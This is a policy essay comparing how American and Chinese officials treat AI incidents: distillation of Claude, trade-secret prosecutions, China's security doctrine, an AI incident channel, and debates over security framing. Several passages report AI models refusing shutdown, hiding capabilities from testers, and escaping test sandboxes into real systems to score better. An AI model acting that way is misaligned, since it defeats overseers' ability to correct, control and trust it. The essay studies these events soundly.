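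CNAS relies partly on an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges with Claude amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of R1's training, and concludes that the copied data would be far larger even if the three companies had divided it. But the companies' shares were very unequal. If every exchange was about the same length, Lambert's estimate gives these totals:

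| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 122 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |

DeepSeek's share would then be smaller than R1's set of examples. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, but Anthropic's figures are far better evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, the company that first alarmed Washington.

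Chinese developers have also made advances they could not have copied from a chatbot's answers. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's designs for processing long texts efficiently. Kratsios himself wrote that copies made by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026).

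### The accusers' interests

Anthropic used its February report to defend export controls on chips, a policy that also holds back its Chinese competitors. Critics had cited DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic replied that this success depended in significant part on American models, and that copying on this scale also requires advanced chips. CNAS warns that distillation saves Chinese companies computing power, because American computers produce the answers. Both can be true, since the copier still needs chips to train on the answers. But if copying saves a lot of computing power, chip controls will do less to stop it than Anthropic suggests.

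The American companies also trained their models on other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims over the pirated copies go ahead. When Anthropic complained about distillation five months after the settlement, Elon Musk mocked it for objecting to the theft of material it had stolen. Someone who accepts the judge's distinction can object to the use of false accounts without objecting to distillation itself, but would also have to object to the pirated books.

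China's commerce ministry called distillation normal practice and accused the United States of double standards, noting that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished the companies. The ministry was right that the technique is common, but its statement, as Xinhua reports it, did not address the false accounts.

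### A lead over a named rival

An intruder broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials, and a description of that harm need not mention another country. The harm from distillation is harder to describe that way. Claude works as well after 16 million suspicious exchanges as it did before, so anyone explaining what America lost has to say who caught up with it.

Just Security puts the average American lead over Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months. If copying cut that lead to four months, American companies might lose customers to cheaper competitors, which is an ordinary commercial injury. That injury becomes a national one only if officials treat the companies' lead as the country's. The September advisory does this by describing the copying as "threatening U.S. technological leadership". In securitization theory, that leadership is the referent object, the valuable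 thing under threat.

Copying leads to talk of a race more directly than accidents do, because a shrinking lead seems like a reason to move faster and reveal less. After an accident, people can at least ask whether every developer should be more careful. Toner warned the senators that companies must not use the fear of theft as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She pointed out that most of what the public needs to know, such as the results of safety tests, would be of little use to a competitor.

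### Two Google engineers

The case of Linwei Ding shows that the framing of a theft can depend on whether it benefits a Chinese company or the Chinese state. Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to a private account in 2022 and 2023, while he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who said that Ding had stolen for China's government in a "high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence".

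In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China catch up in computing power. But Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

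In October, while Ding was appealing, the State Department went further and sanctioned five Chinese entities in his business network (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The department did not have to prove to a judge that any of them worked for the Chinese government.

Anthony Levandowski, another Google engineer, took thousands of files on self-driving cars shortly before he left in 2016 to found a start-up, which Uber soon bought. Google's self-driving company sued Uber and settled for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months, a longer term than Ding's. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

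Judges punished both men for theft, and the one whose stolen secrets went to an American company got the longer sentence. The executive branch responded with espionage charges and sanctions in the Chinese case and a pardon in the American one. This supports the perpetrator explanation for officials who can choose their response, but less so for courts, which must apply the same law to everyone.

### Copying between American companies

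CNAS defines adversarial distillation as copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under its control. An American company that copied Claude through thousands of false accounts would break the same terms of service as a foreign one, but its copying would not meet this definition.

American developers have had milder disputes with each other. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice. Anthropic did not publicly accuse OpenAI of distillation, and the companies dealt with the dispute themselves. According to the Fudan article, by April 2026 the two were sharing information with Google about Chinese attempts to copy their models.

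Earlier copying by American academics caused no alarm either. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on the answers of an OpenAI model. They allowed only non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' answers to build competing models.

None of these cases involved deception on the scale that Anthropic alleged against MiniMax, so they can't show that nationality alone explains the difference. A fairer test would be an American company that secretly held 13 million exchanges with a competitor's model. The competitor would probably sue, and prosecutors might consider computer-fraud charges. The NSA would be very unlikely to warn of a threat to American leadership, because an American company would still have the lead.

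## How China reads AI incidents

American agencies stretched the usual idea of national security to cover a commercial lead when they called distillation a threat to technological leadership. Chinese officials have less need to stretch it, because their doctrine already counts technology, data and AI as fields of national security, along with food, culture and the deep sea. They can call almost any AI incident a security matter without accusing anyone, so the label is weaker evidence of blame when they use it than when American officials do.

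### The comprehensive national security concept

Xi Jinping introduced the concept of "comprehensive national security" on April 15, 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Communist Party body he chairs. He listed eleven fields, including military, economic, cultural, ecological and nuclear security. Official lists have since grown to about twenty, and AI is now one of them.

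In Xi's formula, political security is the foundation of all other fields of security, and it means above all protecting the party's rule. An AI-generated rumour about a party leader can therefore count as a more basic threat than an AI-run attack on a factory.

The National Security Law of 2015 turned the concept into law. It defines national security broadly, as the relative absence of internal or external threats to the government, the country's territory, the people's welfare, economic development and "other major interests". More specific laws cover espionage, intelligence, data and computer networks. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that supports research and calls for closer monitoring of risks. Zou Xuegeng (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, writes that the worst failures to protect a network can now cost a company 10 million yuan (about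 $1.4 million).

Two bodies matter most for AI incidents. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign espionage and counter-intelligence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and AI services. An incident handled by the CAC is with the usual regulator, even if everyone involved describes it in security terms.

Legal powers must also be interpreted differently in China. AI services for the public must pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. In the United States, a scheme to register and control powerful models would probably require securitization first, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argued. In China registration is routine, so it is not an exceptional power and does not indicate an emergency.

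Under the doctrine, some AI harms go to the civil courts rather than the security services. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges how to handle disputes over AI. According to Zou, judges should generally ask who was at fault, and should treat making and using a recognizable digital double without the person's consent as a violation of their rights. A Chinese victim of an ordinary deepfake goes to a civil court, much as an American would.

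### Security talk as mobilization

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to China in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). He argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, scholars and the public behind its plans for the technology. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the party's concern for its own survival and the rivalry with the United States make the message persuasive. Zeng also thought the strategy could backfire, because a nationalistic and inward-looking AI policy would hurt the industry it was meant to help.

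In the original theory, a speaker asks an audience for permission to break the normal rules, but China's leaders already have most of the powers they might ask for. If Zeng is right, they use the language of security to get people to work harder on AI, so an alarming speech may lead to more money for chip research without any emergency measures.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in the CAC's magazine on September 13, 2026. He invokes the comprehensive concept in the opening paragraph, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, and then lists six risks. The table follows the Chinese text in the financial site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

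| Risk | Chen's examples | Whom he blames |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread political rumours | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattacks | Models that quickly find software flaws and combine them into attacks | "Some countries and organizations" |
| Espionage and leaks | Data mining by foreign spies, secrets typed into foreign AI products, insecure AI agents | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless Chinese users |
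| Unequal development | Entity lists, technology controls and closed models | "Relevant countries" |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information | Nobody in particular |
| Warfare | Military AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Nobody in particular |

Under the second risk, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI finds flaws on an industrial scale. He said such abilities put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. But Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

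The American government had been just as worried about Mythos. In June the Commerce Department restricted a later version because foreigners might misuse it. In September Chen warned about the same family of models because people outside China already had them. Two rival governments were alarmed by the same product, which supports the danger explanation.

But Chen mentioned no Chinese model among his six risks. A minister concerned only with danger might have included Kimi K3 because of its weak safeguards. If Chen had done so, he would have had to explain why a Chinese company was giving the model away while Beijing was promoting open models as the fair alternative to American ones.

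The fourth risk, the oddest in a list of dangers from AI, is that certain countries restrict technology "in the name of" protecting national security. Chen was plainly complaining about the United States, yet he stretches national security himself to cover biased algorithms. Both governments use the term broadly when it suits them and object when the other does so.

Chen's proposals were much less dramatic than his warnings. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, faster legislation and more research into chips and software. None of these is an emergency measure, and the research is industrial policy. This is close to what we would expect from Zeng's argument.

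### Loss of control in the governance framework

Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. A day later, the standards committee TC260 made loss of control a central concern of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which it had drafted under the CAC's guidance.

Chinese regulators have worried about losing control of AI for some time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, traces this concern through earlier versions of their framework. According to the 2024 version, it could not be ruled out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.

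The 2026 version reports that some of this has already happened. TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, hid their capabilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real systems elsewhere to get a better score. The last example is almost certainly OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, though TC260 does not name a company or country in that passage. The committee also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might escape human control.

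The framework is more even-handed about Chinese technology than Chen was. TC260 criticizes closed models, which most leading American companies sell, because outsiders can't inspect their safeguards. It also admits that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair every copy, the same problems that worry American officials about Kimi K3. But the framework also reflects the rivalry. Its list of technical weaknesses includes, alongside faulty software components and the risks of AI agents, an entry on "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips.

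Companies do not have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told the state broadcaster in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard for judging them. Companies in China need the regulator's approval to launch a product, so they probably have a strong incentive to follow the framework.

### Planning for an AI emergency

China began planning for AI emergencies before the escapes of 2026. Beijing's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI security alongside more familiar dangers. That April, Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. TC260 repeats this list almost word for word in its principle on loss of control.

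Since November 2025, China has given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident, whereas the American rule, once it takes effect, will allow 72 hours. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

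It is hard to judge how well this would work in a real emergency. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, conceded in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. An agency with an hour to react would want those tests done beforehand.

Most of this is riskification, and the rules would apply equally to Chinese and foreign systems. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) takes the same approach. Weng, a doctoral student at the party's main school for officials, asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident" and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. An accident of this kind does not require an enemy, since the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl failed during a test.

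### The OpenAI break-in and Kimi K3

The July break-in at Hugging Face was an American failure, and Chinese officials could easily have used it to blame the United States. Instead, at a press conference on September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, treated the recent escapes as a shared hazard and attributed them only to several "tech giants". Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that she called for a high level of vigilance against extreme loss of control.

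Wang treated American models breaking into real systems as everyone's problem, but she treated American tests of Chinese models as a hostile act. Three points later in the same briefing, she accused unnamed countries of "technological hegemony" and of concocting false test reports to smear other countries' models. She probably meant evaluations like those CAISI had published of DeepSeek and Kimi K3.

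Wang may have left out the companies' nationality because by September a Chinese model had reportedly escaped as well. Or she may have wanted Chinese developers to take the warning personally, which they might not have done if she had described the escapes as an American problem. The perpetrator explanation would have predicted more blame, since the two governments trust each other so little.

In two weeks, three official sources described AI risks in three ways. The counter-intelligence minister began with hostile forces, while the regulator and the standards committee began with flaws in the technology. All three emphasized the problems their institutions exist to handle, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found among American agencies. This supports the teller explanation and is a reason not to treat Chen's article as China's whole view. The complaint about technology controls appears in all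 three, so it is probably a settled party line.

*Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (Heng Yu, 2026) presents Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox as the latest of several that summer, after incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The headline describes Kimi as a star pupil who escaped only to find the answers. The article also quotes Frontier Security, the American firm behind the embarrassing news, which criticised Kimi for lacking the safeguards of other advanced models. Chinese reporters could have blamed the firm, especially since the British AI Security Institute had called its claims "inaccurate and irresponsible", but the article reports this dispute without making it the main story.

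One article on a technology site shows that a Chinese writer could discuss a national champion's failure as an ordinary product story, with a joke, and publish it on a major news portal. A single article can't represent the Chinese press as a whole.

### AI tools and the WeChat worm

The Ministry of State Security regularly uses its WeChat account to warn the public about AI tools. In August 2025, for example, it explained how false material in training data could cause errors in models used in finance and medicine. This can happen without any foreign involvement.

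An Austrian programmer created OpenClaw, an AI agent that can take over much of a user's computer. Early in 2026 it became a craze in China, where people nicknamed it "the lobster". Chen put it under espionage and leaks, because outsiders might take control of the device or obtain private data. Wang warned that an attacker could turn such agents from capable assistants into undercover accomplices. Neither accused the programmer or his country of anything. A Chinese spy agency had publicly warned against a foreign product because of its bad security. In Washington, such a warning would usually mean that officials suspected a foreign government.

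An incident in California tested how China would react to an AI threat from abroad. A small team of programmers said it had used AI to build a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could easily have compromised millions of WeChat accounts. More than a billion people use the app to talk, pay and deal with the authorities. The team announced the worm but did not release it, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026).

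Chinese officials appear to have said little in public about an American-built weapon against China's most important app, even though it would seem easy to present as a threat from a rival. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that such problems "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China". Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within two days, and has restricted what others may publish about them. Officials may have responded forcefully in private. A man AFP interviewed in Shanghai was unworried and thought it was good that somebody had found the flaw so that it could be fixed.

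### Common ground or containment?

Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that the two governments were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks". Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that the Chinese government sees AI as like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation. But he added that jumps in ability, well-known incidents and the automation of AI research had all made it a higher priority. That fits the framework's change from imagined escapes to real ones.

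*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Xi has also said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, most recently to President Trump. The two governments have since set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke attributes Xi's interest to his wish to maintain order. If so, that interest is likely to last, because a party that puts political security first has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls.

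The other reading is that Beijing sees American talk of safety as a plan to keep China behind. Sun also gave this view, saying that China worried that "security" might become "a tool to restrict its technological development". Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as fearmongering. The party newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, drew a different conclusion, suggesting that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worried the Americans.

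The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic has argued for both safety rules and limits on China's access to chips, and when asked about slowing down, Trump said that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. A pause that kept both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead. However, Chinese regulators can't simply have picked up their fear of losing control from America, since they wrote it into their own framework in 2024, two years before the escapes.

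Both readings can be right. Chinese and American officials largely agree that a model might escape or help someone attack a power grid, but they disagree about remedies, especially those that would burden China more than the United States. Chinese officials are therefore likely to be more receptive to an exchange of test methods or a warning about a particular flaw than to a general slowdown, and least receptive to any of these if it comes with new controls on chips.

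## The responses each type of incident is likely to provoke

Chinese officials can call almost any AI incident a security matter without changing how they handle it. In the United States the label affects the response more, and past cases give some idea of when officials will use it and what they will do next.

The forecasts in the table are for the United States, which has the most public evidence. Evidence counts as fairly firm if several similar cases ended in similar ways, moderate if the cases are few, old or mild, and weak if there is only one case or an analogy.

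| Type of incident | Likely lead | Likely legal power | Do officials blame a rival? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a hostile state | FBI, CISA and the NSA | Sanctions, court orders to seize the attackers' servers | Usually, unless an accusation would cost too much | Fairly firm for older cyberattacks, weak for AI |
| Misuse by criminals | FBI and the department responsible for the victim's sector | Criminal law, emergency powers if an essential service stops | Seldom, though they may criticize a state that shelters the criminals | Moderate |
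| Domestic model out of control | The developer, under pressure from Congress and state attorneys general | Demands for records, possible lawsuits | No, but some cite China as a reason not to regulate | Moderate |
| Foreign model out of control | Commerce Department, if the model is Chinese | Limits on buying or using the product | Probably, if a Chinese model does serious damage | Weak |
| Discovery of a dangerous capability | NSA and Commerce Department | Export controls, informal requests | Only as a possible thief or user | Moderate for hacking and code-breaking, weak for anything else |
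| Biological attack | Health agencies, then the FBI | Criminal law, emergency use of medicines, laboratory rules | Perhaps at first, then as the investigation suggests | Moderate for attacks without AI, weak for AI |
| Election deepfake | State prosecutors and regulators if domestic, intelligence agencies if foreign | Fraud and telephone rules, or sanctions | Only if it is foreign and the administration wants to say so | Moderate |
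| Theft or copying of AI secrets | Justice Department for theft, security agencies for distillation | Trade-secret law, sanctions | Nearly always, if a Chinese company benefits | Fairly firm |

Even when officials blame a hostile state, they may do little about it. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools that a Chinese contractor had operated. The targets included NASA and the Senate, and the contractor's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. The seizure ended spying that had gone on since 2018, but it did not punish the government agencies that had paid for it.

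### A city that can't send its water bills

The forecasts change with the facts of the incident. Suppose, for example, that a city in Ohio pays a software company to run its water billing. The company's AI agent, built on an American model, wrongly classifies thousands of accounts as corrupt and shuts the billing system down for nine days. The water keeps flowing, but nobody can pay a bill or open an account.

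The city would demand that the software company fix the problem and might sue for its losses. The state attorney general might ask for the agent's logs. CISA might offer technical help, but hardly anyone in Washington would call this a national-security matter, because the harm was small and unintended.

If criminals had used the agent to demand a ransom, the FBI would investigate. If the hackers had ties to Iran, the FBI, CISA and the NSA would probably name Iran in a public warning, as they did after real attacks on American infrastructure in April 2026. The city would still get mostly advice, because a delay in water billing is weak grounds for new sanctions.

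Officials would probably be cautious if they couldn't identify the culprit. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a source, although Taiwan has more reason than most governments to suspect China. The survey experiments suggest that voters in Ohio might be less cautious.

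Suppose the failure was again an accident, but the software company had built its agent on Kimi K3 and ran it on its own computers. The repair would be the same, and Moonshot would have had no contact with the city. But members of Congress who already wanted to restrict Chinese models would have an American victim to cite. A ban on using such models in public services would probably attract more support than a rule about supervising agents, even though only the rule would prevent the same accident with an American model. A French model would probably be treated much like an American one. These forecasts are the least certain, because no real case closely resembles this one.

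Physical harm would affect which officials take charge more than it would affect whom they blame. Suppose the original agent, running on its American model, got from the billing computers into the treatment plant's controls and changed the chlorine dose, making hundreds of people ill. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue emergency orders when contaminated drinking water threatens health. The president can also declare an emergency to help pay for clean water, as Obama did in 2016 when lead from old pipes poisoned the water in Flint, Michigan.

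Serious harm does not always bring in the security agencies. In Flint, officials treated the water poisoning as a failure of public health and local government. If an AI agent caused a similar poisoning, people would also fear that the same model might do the same thing in other cities the next day. That fear would greatly help the lawmakers who want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to shut models down.

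The victim's identity could matter even if the harm stayed small. If the billing system belonged to an army base, the Pentagon would probably look for an intruder before it accepted that the agent had made a mistake. It could also drop the supplier or label it a supply-chain risk. If the same system failed in Monterrey, Washington would probably say nothing, as it did after the real breaches in Mexico.

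### The channel for AI incidents

Rival governments can also cooperate on AI incidents as a security matter. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for their governments to warn each other about serious incidents.

That Sunday, a few days before the leaders met, economic officials from the two countries had discussed the idea, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After the summit, the two governments announced the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according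 to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

By the four markers, this was only partly security treatment. Bessent spoke of national security, and the channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use in a crisis. But the Treasury led the talks on the American side, perhaps simply because Bessent was already negotiating with China over trade. Nobody used an exceptional power, and China appeared as the partner to be warned rather than the culprit.

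The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the public has only two short announcements, which use different names for the technology. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but if American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, they might not report an accident with a cheap agent like the one in Ohio.

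Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents each side would have to report or how the other should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

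The Cold War offers a model for a clearer agreement. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. An AI agreement could similarly require countries to report a model that has left its developer's control and reached systems abroad, and to try to stop it.

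Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own most AI models, so Washington can warn Beijing about an escaped model only if the developer has noticed the escape and told someone in government. The problem may be worse in China. According to Lee, Chinese developers do not report on criminal misuse of their products as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what most users do with it.

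It is also unclear which government would report some incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. If Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ran out of control on a server in Ohio, American officials would almost certainly hear about it first.

A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation, according to the EconoTimes article on the November talks, and such a channel would not have helped Australia. China's foreign ministry said after the summit that it wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges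 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That would include countries like Australia, but a warning sent through a large international body might arrive too late.

### What the November talks produced

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the AI dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

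Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. The reported agreement goes further than the November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

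China's official summary of the meeting was vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The details matter a great deal because a person who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software counts as "involved".

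By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that the AI dialogue had held its planned November session or that the channel was working, though officials may have made progress in private. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The channel still has some value despite its modest results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in the same EconoTimes article, thought cooperation could begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, although distrust might hinder it. An alert would be most useful in the first hours of an incident, before officials have decided whom to blame. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face in July, a call from Washington, if believed, could have kept Beijing from treating the intrusion as an American attack.

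### Staying ahead of China

Trump supported the channel while refusing to slow AI development. On the day of the September summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China felt the same way, but The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House that day.

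Trump's main argument, that a slowdown would help China catch up, is reasonable if only American companies slow down. It is much weaker against a slowdown by both countries if someone can check that China is complying. Officials who take the race seriously therefore have a reason to work on verification, which would make a joint slowdown less risky for both sides.

Bessent made a similar argument after Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but he also said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A better model can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But a lead can't stop a hacker from using a Chinese model that is already good enough for an attack, and hackers have used American models too.

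The rivalry also shaped policy around the summit. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to the EconoTimes article on the incident channel, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which its ministries justified partly by the risk that AI could escape control. Each government can therefore present measures that protect its own industry as precautions against a danger to everyone.

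In mid-September Trump also announced a new agency called AI Force, which Lee's article presents as a response to the AI company leaders who had called for a slowdown. The name recalls the Space Force, which Trump made a branch of the military in 2019, but it is weak evidence of what the agency will do. If AI Force could investigate accidents and order a developer to fix a model, it would fill a gap that the July break-in exposed. If its job were mainly to help America win the AI race, it would have little reason to publicize the failures of American companies.

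### Does security treatment help?

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Alejandro Ortega, 2025) gives a detailed proposal for treating AI incidents as security matters. Before deploying a frontier model, developers would have to prepare a "national security case", an evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. After deployment, they would have to report incidents to a government agency, which would then help decide how developers should change their safety and security procedures.

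Ortega's proposal borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Nuclear plants and airlines already have to report failures that don't involve a foreign enemy, so his proposal would cover the July break-in as well as an attack by Chinese hackers. The word "security" mainly serves to justify making reporting compulsory.

Treating an incident as a security matter can also speed up the response, as with the June export controls on Claude Fable 5, and bring in money, as after the anthrax letters. Security agencies have access to secret information about who ordered an attack, and companies can tell them in confidence about unrepaired flaws.

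These advantages come with drawbacks. The export controls shut out the British government's testers as well as potential spies, and some of the biodefense money paid for more laboratories from which a pathogen might escape. Other developers also can't learn from information that stays secret.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) argues that AI companies and some AI safety groups have used the idea of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify accepting more danger than society would otherwise allow. It also argues that these groups have replaced established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones, which makes it easier to rush AI into military use.

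Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet demanding safety standards, as nuclear and defence systems have traditionally had to. They object that people invoke national security to lower these standards when it ought to raise them. Ortega's proposal partly answers this objection, because it would add duties for developers. But officials would decide how much risk a national security case could allow, and they might allow a lot if they feared losing a race.

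*Mutually Assured Deregulation* opposes the race itself. It argues that weaker rules will not deliver a lasting lead, because the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation, or that it improves security, since poorly controlled models can help a country's enemies. The point about the lead is the strongest. A few months' advantage is worth less if the safety work skipped to gain it takes years to replace. But a few months could matter a great deal if AI soon speeds up its own development, so the argument depends on how fast AI progresses.

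Much of this dispute arises because the two sides are discussing different policies. Ortega wants the government to have more power over developers, whereas *Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects to officials citing a rival as a reason for it to have less. A government could require incident reports on national-security grounds without promising to beat China. It is less clear that it would keep the two separate, since the same officials often talk about both, as Bessent did after Shenzhen.

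Researchers could settle part of the dispute by comparing similar failures handled by security agencies and by ordinary regulators. They could record how long the repair took, whether other developers received a useful warning, whether the same failure happened again, and whether the rules for domestic developers had become stricter or looser a year later. Ortega's side would have the better case if security agencies got flaws repaired sooner and the rules became no weaker, while the critics would have the better case if the main results were secrecy and exemptions for American companies.

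The June export controls are a mixed first example, because Anthropic repaired the flaw quickly but the government did not publish its reasons. Aviation investigators, by contrast, publish the causes of a crash so that every airline can learn from it. AI investigators could do the same once a flaw is repaired, withholding only the details that would help an attacker.
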